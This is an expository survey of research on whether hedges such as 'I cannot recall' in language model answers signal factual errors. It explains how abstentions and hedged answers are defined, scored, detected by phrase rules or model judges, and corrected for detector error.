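# Hedges such as "I cannot recall" as signals of error in language models

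## What would make "I cannot recall" a useful signal?

A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a great deal of it, and people ask such programs factual questions every day. The model can answer from trained-in memory, meaning the facts it can reproduce from its weights alone (the numbers that training adjusts). It can also answer from supplied memory, meaning notes, retrieved records or earlier conversation in its input. Either can fail, and the model often answers anyway, but sometimes its reply contains words like "I cannot recall", "I'm not sure" or "possibly".

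Linguists use the term "epistemic markers" for words that show how far a speaker commits to a claim. Hedges are the markers that lower the stated certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) call these weakeners and their opposites, such as "I'm 100% certain", strengtheners. Readers can notice a hedge without extra work, so it would be a handy warning of error if it appeared mainly on wrong answers. To measure whether it does, researchers have to agree on what counts as an answer, a hedge and an error.

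### Three replies to one question

Suppose someone asks three models what year Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole. The correct answer is 1911. The first model replies "He reached it in 1912", which is the year Scott got there. The second replies "I cannot recall" and gives no year. The third replies "I cannot recall exactly, but I think it was 1911."

The reply with 1912 is a plain answer because it gives a year without expressing doubt. "I cannot recall" with nothing after it is an abstention, a reply that gives no answer. The reply with 1911 is a hedged answer. It opens with the same three words as the abstention but also gives a year, so it can be marked against an answer key. In this example, the hedged answer is right and the plain answer is wrong. Phrase matching, which sorts replies by a fixed list of words, can easily put the abstention and the hedged answer in the same category.

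Researchers disagree about whether a hedged answer counts as abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as refusal to answer but treats it as a spectrum, and classes "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as partial abstention. Benchmarks often use a second language model, called an LLM judge, to label replies. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), the judge's instructions list "I am not sure" and other expressions of high uncertainty as examples of abstention, so the reply with 1911 might well count as abstention. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a benchmark for machines that answer questions about their surroundings, instead treats "Most likely red" as a best guess and therefore not as abstention. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) likewise scores a reply on its content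 if it commits to a candidate answer.

Sadi and colleagues' rule is better for testing whether hedges signal error. Counting hedged answers as abstentions excludes them from the answers being graded, so nobody can find out whether they are wrong more often than other answers.

The rule can be hard to apply. Two raters in that study agreed on correctness for 92.5% of the replies that both had scored. An audit then found that their agreement was so high because both had made the same mistake. They had marked many replies as incorrect that only asked for missing information ("which team do you mean?"), but these replies are abstentions because they give no answer. Sadi and colleagues reviewed 468 replies with clarifying or refusing language and reclassified 247 of them as abstentions, about a sixth of all the factual replies in the study.

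Abstentions also differ in what they are about. Wen and colleagues take over from earlier work a list of five types of wording:

- the model states that it cannot assist;
- it disputes the question;
- it offers several perspectives and prefers none;
- it sees a risk in the question and answers cautiously, with a disclaimer;
- it declines to give a concrete answer because it lacks the knowledge or the certainty.

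"I cannot recall" is of the last type, the only one of the five that concerns the model's own knowledge. A model that refuses on safety grounds to explain how to make a nerve agent may still have the recipe in its weights, so Wen and colleagues discuss such refusals under human values and treat model knowledge separately. Some wordings are ambiguous out of context ("I can't help with that" gives no reason), so anyone counting these responses has to read the questions too. Using harmless trivia questions mostly avoids this problem.

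### Scoring a reply that gives no answer

We can't mark "I cannot recall" against an answer key of "1911", because the reply contains no year. We would like to know whether the model would have been wrong had it answered.

Some benchmarks avoid the difficulty by fixing in advance which questions a model should decline. Wen and colleagues give the usual formula for abstention precision, the share of a model's abstentions that fall on those questions. This measure is reasonable for questions nobody could answer. It works badly for forgotten facts, because a model that lacks a fact and abstains loses precision whenever the question has an answer. A fixed label on the question can't show whether a particular model lacks the fact.

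A more direct check is to ask again and forbid abstention. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, did this with small open models on short factual questions. One of them, OLMo 3 7B, was told to abstain when its chance of being correct was below a stated level, and to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". Its abstentions implied that it had less than an even chance of being correct on 483 of 500 questions. When told never to abstain, it answered 32% of those 483 correctly. Blind guessing would almost never produce a correct name or date, so the model had declined roughly 155 questions that it could answer correctly.

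It would have been wrong on the other 68%. But it had declined all but 17 of the 500 questions, so however it did on those 17, its error rate on the full set must have been between about 66% and 69%. Knowing that it had abstained was therefore almost no help in finding the questions it would miss.

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, ran a similar check on true/false logic problems. They offered three commercial models "Unknown" as an extra option, collected the problems on which the models chose it, and then removed the option. The models got about 66% of those problems right, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. A model would get the same score if it could solve about a third of the problems and guessed on the rest.

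Asking again changes the prompt, and abstention is very sensitive to the prompt. Across the 12 model versions in Moon's main set, the line about replying with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%, on the same questions and with the same stated threshold. Ling and colleagues swapped "Unknown" for random words such as "Cerulean", and the models chose those almost as often. A forced answer is therefore decent evidence of what a model can produce under a different instruction, but weaker evidence of what it would have written instead of abstaining.

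The alternative is to leave the prompt alone and sample many answers. Models pick their words with some randomness, so the same question can draw different replies. If 20 replies all give 1911, the model has a settled answer, but if the years vary widely, it is guessing. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, draw further replies to the same question, have an LLM judge decide which contradict the original claim, and subtract the contradicting share from 1. With 5 contradictions in 20 replies, the result is 0.75. This is the usual estimate of intrinsic confidence, meaning how sure the model is, regardless of how sure it sounds. If a model abstains once but names a year in other samples, those years can also be checked against the answer key. If it abstains every time, there are no answers to compare, so forcing an answer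 is the only one of the two methods that can be used.

### A worked example with 1,000 answers

Suppose a hypothetical model is asked 1,250 questions, abstains on 250 and answers 1,000, getting 400 of those wrong. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 80%. Its selective risk, the error rate among its answers, is 40%. The two figures should be reported together because a model can achieve a low selective risk by declining every difficult question.

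A single error count can also hide changes in coverage and selective risk. Sadi and colleagues asked five models factual questions in full, then again with the key name or description removed. Coverage, the share of prompts the models answered, fell from 98.3% to 66.3%. Wrong answers fell slightly as a share of all prompts, from 38.5% to 34.5%, but selective risk, the share of answers that were wrong, rose from 39.1% to 52.0%.

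Now let the invented model hedge some of its 1,000 answers:

| | Hedged | Not hedged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Right | 66 | 534 | 600 |
| Total | 166 | 834 | 1,000 |

Hedge precision is the share of hedged answers that are wrong, here 100 of 166, or 60%. Hedge recall is the share of wrong answers that are hedged, here 100 of 400, or 25%. Among answers without a hedge, 300 of 834 are wrong, or 36%. The odds of error are 100 to 66 with a hedge and 300 to 534 without one, so they are about 2.7 times as high with a hedge. This association would be easy to detect in a study of this size, even though three quarters of the errors are not hedged.

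AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) puts both facts into one number. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is what chance would give and 1 is perfect. In the example, 25% of wrong answers and 11% of right ones carry a hedge. The wrong answer has a hedge and the right one lacks it in 0.25 × 0.89, or about 22%, of pairs. The reverse happens in 0.75 × 0.11, or about 8%. The remaining 70% or so are ties. Adding half the ties to the 22% gives 0.57, and for any yes-or-no signal the sum simplifies to

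AUROC = (1 + share of wrong answers hedged − share of right answers hedged) / 2 = (1 + 0.25 − 0.11) / 2 = 0.57.

The invented proportions are close to real ones: Sadi and colleagues found hedges on 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones.

Hedges are useful for choosing which answers to check, since looking up all 166 hedged answers would catch 100 errors, while looking up 166 answers at random would catch about 66. Throwing the hedged answers away and trusting the rest would help less, because it would only lower the error rate from 40% to 36% and would also discard 66 correct answers.

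Neither precision nor recall alone can show that a hedge is a useful signal. If the model hedged every answer, recall would be 100%, but precision would be only 40%, the model's overall error rate, and AUROC would be 0.5. If it hedged only one answer, and that answer was wrong, precision would be 100% but recall would be 0.25%.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed methods that estimate a model's confidence from signals such as agreement between samples, and found AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. They then simulated a model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce the error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model also had to withhold 52% of its correct ones. This loss became negligible only at an AUROC of 0.95 or above. A hedge with an AUROC of 0.57 is therefore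 far too weak to filter answers automatically, though it can still help a reader decide what to look up.

### Sure and wrong

AUROC depends only on how answers rank by confidence, while calibration depends on the confidence levels themselves. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is correct, so that claims it presents as 70% likely turn out true 70% of the time. To measure this for hedges, someone first has to decide what number "I think" stands for. Perfect calibration can still be useless, as in Yona and colleagues' example of a model that attaches 60% to every answer and is right 60% of the time. A reader can't use that number to tell the good answers from the bad.

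Faithful calibration compares the words with the model's intrinsic confidence and leaves the truth out of it. The standard score comes from *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024). It splits a response into its separate claims and rates each claim A for decisiveness, dec(A), which is how firmly the wording asserts it, and for intrinsic confidence, conf(A). Both run from 0 to 1. Faithfulness is then 1 minus the average gap:

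faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) Σ |dec(A) − conf(A)|.

*MetaFaith* (2025) gives the example "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", which makes one flat claim and one hedged claim. If "possibly" rates 0.4 for decisiveness and the model gives 1961 in nine of ten samples, the gap between decisiveness and consistency is 0.5 for the birth year. If the claim about his profession is fully decisive and fully consistent, its gap is 0, and the response scores 0.75. The fault here is unnecessary hedging. The opposite fault is stating something flatly when the model's samples disagree on it.

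The South Pole question shows how the two kinds of calibration can differ. A model that answers 1912 in every sample, without a hedge, is perfectly faithful on that answer but wrong. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and argue that only better knowledge can remove them. On their account, a faithful "I am uncertain" means that the model would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again, whether or not its current answer is wrong.

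Honest mistakes are common enough to matter. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) found that models can give false answers with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) looked for errors that a model repeats in all of 15 further samples. In the Qwen and Llama families of that time, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while these self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so. A detector based on disagreement between samples reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the inconsistent errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones, which is close to chance or worse. A model whose hedges exactly followed its intrinsic confidence would leave every self-consistent error unhedged, so faithfulness alone cannot raise hedge recall above the share of errors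 that are inconsistent.

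## How can hedges be detected without a model as judge?

To measure hedge precision or hedge recall, researchers must first sort the replies into plain answers, hedged answers and abstentions. People can sort a few hundred replies by hand, but studies often collect many thousands, so researchers either prompt an LLM judge or write fixed rules. Rules cost almost nothing to run, anyone can inspect them, and they give the same labels every time. But they miss some hedges, because a model can express doubt in far more ways than anyone can list.

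### A detector in five steps

A simple detector can take most of its parts from two published detectors. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, counted hedges in models' explanations of their verdicts on personal disputes from Reddit. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, detected abstentions by models that they had prompted, steered or trained not to discuss harmless topics such as rivers. For factual questions, the detector must also check whether the response contains a candidate answer.

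1. Put the reply in lower case, expand contractions so that "can't" becomes "cannot", and split the text into sentences.
2. Compare each sentence with two lists. One holds no-answer phrases such as "cannot recall" and "do not know", and the other holds hedges such as "I think", "possibly", "uncertain" and "may". Match only at word boundaries, so that "may" doesn't match inside "maybe" or "dismay".
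3. Cancel a match if a negation comes just before it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva do this when "not", "no", "never", "neither", "nor" or "n't" is among the three preceding tokens (roughly, words).
4. Apply a length rule, for replies that start by declining and then answer anyway. Vasisht and colleagues reclassify a reply as an answer if more than 100 words follow the no-answer phrase and they include a turn such as "However, here is...".
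5. Look for a candidate answer, such as a year if the question asks for one. A reply with a candidate and a surviving match is a hedged answer. A candidate without a match makes it a plain answer, and a match without a candidate makes it an abstention. If there is neither, a person should read the reply, because it may be a clarifying question.

The check for a candidate answer has to accept any year, not only the correct one. If it searched only for the correct answer, it would count every wrong hedged answer as an abstention, and hedge precision would be zero. Years are easy to find. For names, a rule can search the original text, before step 1 removes the capitals, for capitalised words that don't appear in the question, but it will also pick up names the reply mentions in passing.

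Here are five invented replies to the question of what year Amundsen reached the South Pole:

| Reply | Surviving match | Year | Detector's label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I cannot recall." | cannot recall | none | abstention | abstention |
| "I cannot recall exactly, but I think it was 1911." | cannot recall, I think | 1911 | hedged answer | hedged answer |
| "In 1911. Visitors may board his ship in Oslo." | may | 1911 | hedged answer | plain answer |
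| "The date is not uncertain: it was 1911." | none | 1911 | plain answer | plain answer |
| "Don't quote me on this, but 1912." | none | 1912 | plain answer | hedged answer |

The detector gets three of the five right. It gets the visitors example wrong because "may" expresses permission there, not doubt. One fix is to count only hedges in the same sentence as the year, but the detector would then miss "It was 1911. I'm not certain, though." Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rules would also count the month in "May 1911" as a hedge, because they ignore capitals when matching.

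The negation rule correctly cancels the match in "not uncertain", but it can also cancel real hedges. In "I'm not sure, but possibly 1911", the word "not" falls within three words of "possibly", so the rule cancels that match. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's list doesn't include "not sure", so the sentence would be counted as having no hedge. Adding "not sure" to the list fixes this case, as does ending the window at a comma or "but". However, they designed the rules for paragraphs of explanation and left out anything under 20 words, which would exclude all five of the replies above.

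None of the replies is long enough to trigger the length rule. This matters most for "I cannot recall exactly, but I think it was 1911." Vasisht and colleagues' detector would call this reply an abstention, because their list contains "I cannot" and the rest of the sentence is far shorter than 100 words. That approach was reasonable for a study of refusals, but a study of hedged answers needs the candidate check.

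Matching text against a list of hedges will catch "Don't quote me on this" only if that phrase is on the list, and no list can include every phrase like it.

### What belongs on the list

Phrase lists tend to fit the task they were written for. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for invented facts that includes requests a model should decline, such as finding references for a false claim. Many phrases on its list suit a search assistant, such as "No sources found". Others are very general, such as "Unfortunately,", which would flag a good answer containing the sentence "Unfortunately, Scott arrived five weeks later."

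"I cannot recall", "I don't know" and "I'm not sure" are all plain ways to admit ignorance. The HALoGEN list catches only "I don't know" of these, because it contains "I don't". The list from Vasisht and colleagues also catches "I cannot recall", but neither list catches "I'm not sure".

Ravichander and colleagues add rules for particular tasks. They count a reply as an abstention if it is empty, or if it contains no references when the prompt asked for some. On questions that ask for more items than exist, they also count the phrase "no response", which the prompt tells the model to use. For questions about meetings between historical figures who could never have met, they use an LLM judge and count a reply as an abstention if the judge finds that it doesn't confirm the meeting. The judge agreed with hand labels on 83% of a sample of 100. But "Nietzsche and Watt never met" is a correct answer,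 not an abstention in the ordinary sense, so HALoGEN's abstention rates on this task aren't comparable with those of a study that counts only replies without an answer.

Some words also look like hedges but rarely are. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva considered counting "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" as hedges, then read 200 occurrences and found that none expressed doubt. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, merged two earlier lists into one of 536 terms. Three reviewers judged that 386 of the terms made a statement less certain, 104 were neutral, and 46, including "definitely", made it more certain. Counting every match with this list would therefore treat "definitely" as a hedge.

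To lengthen a list of hedges, Chen, Song and Heo (2017), in *A Scalable and Adaptive Method for Finding Semantically Equivalent Cue Words*, started from a small set of words, used software to propose others with similar meanings, and had two judges accept or reject them. This saves work, but the resulting list is probably still incomplete.

The best evidence on detecting hedges without a model as judge comes from *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026), which describes a free tool of the same name. The tool compares what an AI system stores in its memory with the text it came from, and flags any hedge, negation or source that has gone missing. Kwon argues that a list of negations can be nearly complete because English has few explicit ways of saying "not", while the ways of expressing doubt are open-ended. On sentences that experts had annotated for other projects, the negation list found 94% of negations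 and the hedge list found 66% of hedges. About 89% of each list's matches were correct.

Kwon then wrote a set of doubtful phrasings that the tool's lists didn't cover, and added 40 terms to catch them. Recall on that set rose from 25% to 92%, but it was only 14% on a second set written later in the same style. Three more rounds of additions, drawn from other texts, raised this to 29%, or four cases out of 14. With so few cases, the true figure could be between about 12% and 55%. Kwon also chose hard phrasings, so the 66% recall on the annotated texts is a better guess for ordinary prose. Those texts were scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and news, however, not chatbot replies. The tool still missed phrases such as "my sense is" and "scuttlebutt".

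FACTWASH also makes the opposite error. Kwon ran it on mem0, a memory system for AI agents, and it flagged one of five memories from firm sources because the source contained the phrase "system of record" and "record" was on one of the lists. It also flagged five of the eight memories that mem0 had written from hedged hearsay.

### How accurate is phrase matching?

Vasisht and colleagues labelled 1,300 replies by hand and took from them a balanced sample of 467 abstentions and 467 answers. They compared their phrase list with OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge:

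| Method | Abstentions caught | Answers wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 97.6% | 13.1% | 92.3% |
| Phrase list and length rule | 96.4% | 8.8% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 98.9% | 11.8% | 93.6% |
| GPT-4o, examples and reasoning | 94.9% | 7.9% | 93.5% |

Adding the length rule cut wrongly flagged answers from 61 to 41 but raised missed abstentions by six. With it, the rules did about as well as either version of the judge.

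The published counts seem to have the true positive and true negative columns swapped, since the percentages fit a balanced sample only if the two are switched. The phrase list's published precision of 97.4% appears to come from the same mistake. On the corrected counts, 456 of the 517 flagged replies were abstentions, a precision of 88%.

These results may also overstate how well the phrase list works. Some of the prompts told the models to decline with the single word "Abstained", and Llama 3.1 used that word 93% of the time when the prompt contained only instructions. Such uniform wording is much easier to detect than what a model writes on its own.

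Phrase matching did worse on a wider range of models. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, tested a different list of 31 phrases on 200 replies from 32 models. The list wrongly flagged about 4% of the replies that complied, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models declined indirectly. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching agreed with the human consensus on 90.0% of replies, while WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise refusals, agreed on 96.3%.

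All three studies tested refusals, and models may well describe gaps in their memory in more varied language. Their detectors also had to separate only two categories. None tested whether a detector can tell "I cannot recall" from "I cannot recall exactly, but I think it was 1911", the distinction that hedge precision depends on.

### Counts, similarity and learned scores

Phrase matching only detects whether a hedge is present, but a simple count can capture some of the variation in how much doubt a text expresses. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva subtract the number of hedges from the number of confident words such as "clearly", divide by the total number of words, and multiply by 100. A 50-word explanation with one "clearly" and three hedges scores −4.

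Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, checked whether such counts match what readers perceive. They asked people to rate how certain scientific findings sounded in sentences from news reports and abstracts. The number of hedges had an absolute correlation of 0.55 with the ratings, so it explains about 30% of their variation. Their example "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" expresses strong doubt without any hedge word. A language model they trained on the ratings reached a correlation of 0.63 on test sentences. The improvement is modest, but the raters disagreed somewhat, which limits how well any method can do.

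Another option is to compare replies with whole sentences that express uncertainty, instead of with fixed phrases. The usual method turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar numbers. A reply counts as uncertain if its embedding is close enough to that of a reference sentence. This can catch "I'm really not all that certain" even if nobody listed it. But it can also put "I'm sure" near "I'm not sure", because they share most of their words, and somebody has to set the similarity threshold.

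*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023), an early study of GPT-3 and related models, detected hedges by their similarity to 16 reference sentences. It focused on questions with no known answer, and the sentences reflect this, such as "There is no scientific evidence" and "It is impossible to know". Only "I'm not sure" is about what the speaker knows. Detecting failures of memory would call for a different set, with sentences like "I used to know this" and "the name escapes me".

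The most developed alternative is to learn from human ratings how confident a sentence sounds. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, had four commercial models write answers at five levels of confidence, from "high" to "completely uncertain". They collected five confidence ratings from online workers for each of 10,000 answers, on a scale of 0 to 100. They trained DistilRoBERTa, a small language model by current standards, to predict the rating from the sentence.

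The small model had a mean squared error of 50.7 on test sentences, or a typical error of about 7 points on the scale. GPT-5 had a typical error of about 14 points with a direct prompt and 17 with a prompt from earlier research. The small model scored a whole benchmark in 1.3 seconds on a local machine, while GPT-5 took more than ten minutes.

The accuracy figure may be optimistic because it was measured on filtered ratings. Workers disagreed a lot, so Tao and colleagues kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average for each level. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, and only 1,622 of the 10,000 sentences had the three ratings needed for the test set. The filter removed much of the disagreement that makes this task hard. The comparison also favours the small model over GPT-5, because only the small model was trained on ratings that had passed the same filter. About 61%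 of the test sentences belonged to the "moderate" level. I expect larger errors on unfiltered ratings, and on replies written without a request for a particular level of confidence.

Even with a learned score, it is still necessary to check whether a reply contains a candidate answer. Tao and colleagues told workers to give 0 to any reply that declined to answer, so a very low score can mean either an abstention or an answer expressed with great doubt. In their tests of GPT-5 mini with plain prompts, the AUROC of the wording was 0.76 on one set of questions but only 0.54 and 0.57 on two others. They counted abstentions as zero confidence, so abstentions, and not only hedges, may have contributed to the 0.76.

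### Why base rates matter

Vasisht and colleagues used a balanced sample, but in practice abstentions can be much rarer than answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are abstentions, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 13.1% of the other replies. It will flag about 48 abstentions and 124 other replies, giving an estimated abstention rate of about 17% instead of the true 5%. Only 28% of the flagged replies will be abstentions, compared with 88% on a balanced sample.

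A judge would not remove the problem. With the error rates of the more careful GPT-4o prompt, the reported rate would still be about 12%.

If the error rates are known, simple algebra can correct the total. Sensitivity is the share of real abstentions that the detector catches (the same thing as recall), and the false-positive rate is the share of other replies that it wrongly flags. The reported rate is then

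reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate,

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

In the example, this is (0.172 − 0.131) / (0.95 − 0.131) = 0.05. The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for any rate that comes from an LLM judge.

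The corrected abstention rate can be very uncertain when abstentions are rare. The 13.1% comes from 61 errors in 467 answers, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 16%. Across that interval, the corrected rate varies between about 1% and 8%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that the correction becomes unstable when the detector is poor, because the denominator gets close to zero.

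*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives an example of how to handle this. It used a judge to find matching comments in reviews of scientific papers. In a calibration set, the judge recognised 61 of 70 matching pairs and 91 of 94 non-matching pairs. The researchers then drew new random samples of the papers and of these error rates 10,000 times, and applied the formula to each draw to get an interval. They still had to assume that the judge made errors at the same rate on pairs of human-written reviews, which the calibration set didn't include.

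A phrase list can give a nearly correct abstention rate while misclassifying many replies. The list in Vasisht and colleagues' study caught 97.6% of abstentions and wrongly flagged 13.1% of answers, while the list in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* caught 56.4% and wrongly flagged about 4%. If 5% of replies were abstentions, the second list would give a rate of about 6%. This is close to the true rate only because the missed abstentions and false alarms nearly cancel out, and more than half of the flagged replies would be false alarms.

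It is safer to label a random sample of the study's own replies. The estimator PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also covers, starts from the rate that people find in the sample and adjusts it:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (detector's rate on the other replies − detector's rate in sample).

Suppose people find that 6% of the replies in the sample are abstentions. The detector flags 19% of the sample and 17% of the other replies, so the sample probably contains slightly too many abstentions. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 6% + 0.5 × (17% − 19%), or 5%. λ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible.

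Neither formula can correct the results of a detector that finds almost nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an LLM judge monitoring AI agents as they carried out transactions caught only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure, and in one data set it reported no failures. When such a judge reports a rate of zero, the true rate could still fall anywhere in a wide range.

Detection errors also weaken the measured link between hedges and wrong answers, and correcting the total number of hedges leaves the errors in individual labels. If the detector has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate on right and wrong answers, the difference in hedging between them is multiplied by sensitivity minus false-positive rate. In the earlier example with 1,000 answers, 25% of the wrong answers and 11% of the right ones contained hedges. A detector that finds 66% of hedges and wrongly flags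 5% of unhedged answers would flag about 20% and 12% instead, lowering the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.54.

However, the detector's mistakes may not be equally common in right and wrong answers. If wrong answers tend to be longer, they are more likely to contain a "may" that isn't a hedge, which could create an apparent link between hedges and errors where none exists. Comparing answers of similar length would help to rule this out.

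### When is an LLM judge worth using?

The main argument for using a model as judge is that it can recognise wording missing from a list of phrases. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, a model trained to judge refusals agreed with the human labels about as well as the two human annotators agreed with each other. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that an LLM judge correctly classified 95 of 100 replies as refusals or compliance.

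Cost is a weaker argument against model judges than it used to be. Tao and colleagues paid about $3 to score one benchmark with GPT-5 and the longer of their two prompts, and about 11 cents with GPT-5 mini and the shorter one. The trained judge in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* runs on a single graphics card. Cost and delay still matter if a system must label every reply as it arrives.

A stronger objection to using a model as judge is that its labels can become impossible to reproduce if a company changes or withdraws the model. Researchers can mostly avoid this by using a judge with downloadable weights and keeping the exact version, prompt and settings. A phrase list is still easier to preserve, and a reader can see why it flagged a given reply.

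Model judges also make errors, sometimes on hedged replies. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used GPT-4.1 mini to sort free-form moral advice by its verdict. On 59 replies that people also labelled, the model assigned "no verdict" to 40%, compared with 15% to 19% for the two human raters. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suspect that the model treated hedged advice as abstention.

Kwon compared FACTWASH, which uses rules, with model judges asked to decide whether a stored memory would mislead a later reader. On 46 deliberately difficult cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 92% of the bad memories, while the rules caught 58%. On 44 memories written by a real system, the rules caught 95%, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 30%, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 caught 50%. The judges' explanations suggest that they passed memories that kept the central fact but lost the doubt about it. Kwon alone labelled the memories, so the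 exact numbers are uncertain, but the gap is large.

Asking the model a narrower question seems to work better. In another of Kwon's tests, the model saw one sentence at a time, reported whether it contained a hedge, and quoted the hedging words. Code then discarded any answer whose quote was not in the sentence. This raised hedge recall from 62% with the word list to 79%, with almost no change in precision. 400 such calls cost about 16 cents. Rules still made every decision that required comparing two texts.

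For short factual answers, I think it is best to apply rules first, including the check for a candidate answer, and then ask a model only whether the replies that matched no rule express doubt. The rules miss expressions of doubt such as "Don't quote me on this". The model's added flags would also need checking, because Kwon found that letting the model raise new flags on real memories did not improve recall and lowered precision by 7 points.

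Some cases will remain difficult with any method. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators agreed on 97% of refusals but only 49% of partial refusals. Judging the reason for a refusal is harder still. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) tested how well models of that time sorted refusals into detailed types, according to whether the model lacked the ability to answer or declined on principle. The best one matched the majority of human labellers only 52% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing.

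### What a study should report about its detector

A reader needs enough information to repeat the labelling and to judge how far its errors could affect the results. At a minimum, a study should give:

- the full phrase list and matching rules, or the judge's exact version, prompt and settings;
- the label for a reply that contains both "I cannot recall" and an answer, and the rule for finding the answer;
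- the number of correct and incorrect labels in each category, from a random sample of the study's own replies that includes ones the detector did not flag;
- how often two people agreed on those labels, with hedged answers shown separately from clear abstentions;
- the abstention and hedging rates before and after correction, with an interval that includes the uncertainty in the detector's error rates;
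- the detector's error rates on right and wrong answers separately, if the study claims that hedges signal error.

The last item needs the most hand labelling. If only 10% of answers carry a hedge, a random sample of 200 contains about 20 hedged answers, of which perhaps ten are wrong. Sampling extra replies from the groups that the detector flagged, and weighting the results by the size of each group, is more efficient. Labellers should still check some unflagged replies, since hedges missing from the detector's phrase list can only turn up there.

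## Do models say so when their memory is missing?

A detector can count how often a model writes "I cannot recall", but it can't show whether the model's memory had failed. Researchers have to test that separately, by finding out which facts the model has stored or by controlling what its notes contain. Most current models with published figures give a wrong answer more often than they abstain when they can't produce a fact. Wrong answers become more likely when a note is misleading or the reply format doesn't allow "I don't know".

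### Stored facts that a question fails to bring out

When a model can't name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis), training may never have stored the answer in its weights, or the answer may be stored but the question fails to bring it out. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) calls the first an encoding failure and the second a recall failure. Ordinary test scores can't distinguish them because both end in a wrong answer.

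To tell them apart, Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers very probably train on, and had a language model write ten questions about each. Two of the ten test whether a model has stored the fact by recreating the context in which it would have appeared during training. For example, one question asks the model to continue the article on the Scottish band Love and Money, cut off just before it first names the bassist, Bobby Paterson. The other shows the same text and asks for the bassist's name.

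Four more questions test recall, without the article. Two give the band and ask for the bassist, and two work backwards from the bassist to the band. The last four are multiple-choice versions of these. Each model answered every question eight times, and a judge model graded the replies. The score for a question q is

g(q) = correct replies / (correct replies + incorrect replies).

A fact counts as stored if g(q) is above 0.5 on at least one of the two storage questions. It counts as known if g(q) is above 0.5 on all four recall questions. A fact that is stored but not known is a recall failure.

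The strongest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. But they failed to recall 26–34% of all the facts when they had to answer immediately, and 11–12% when they could reason first. Storage was a much bigger problem for small models. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 3, with 1 billion parameters, had not stored 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

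Recall was worst for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-read fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-read fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 84.6% from the popular pages but only 63.3% from the obscure ones. Backward questions were also harder than forward ones for most models, but not in multiple-choice form, where the models could often recognise an answer that they couldn't produce.

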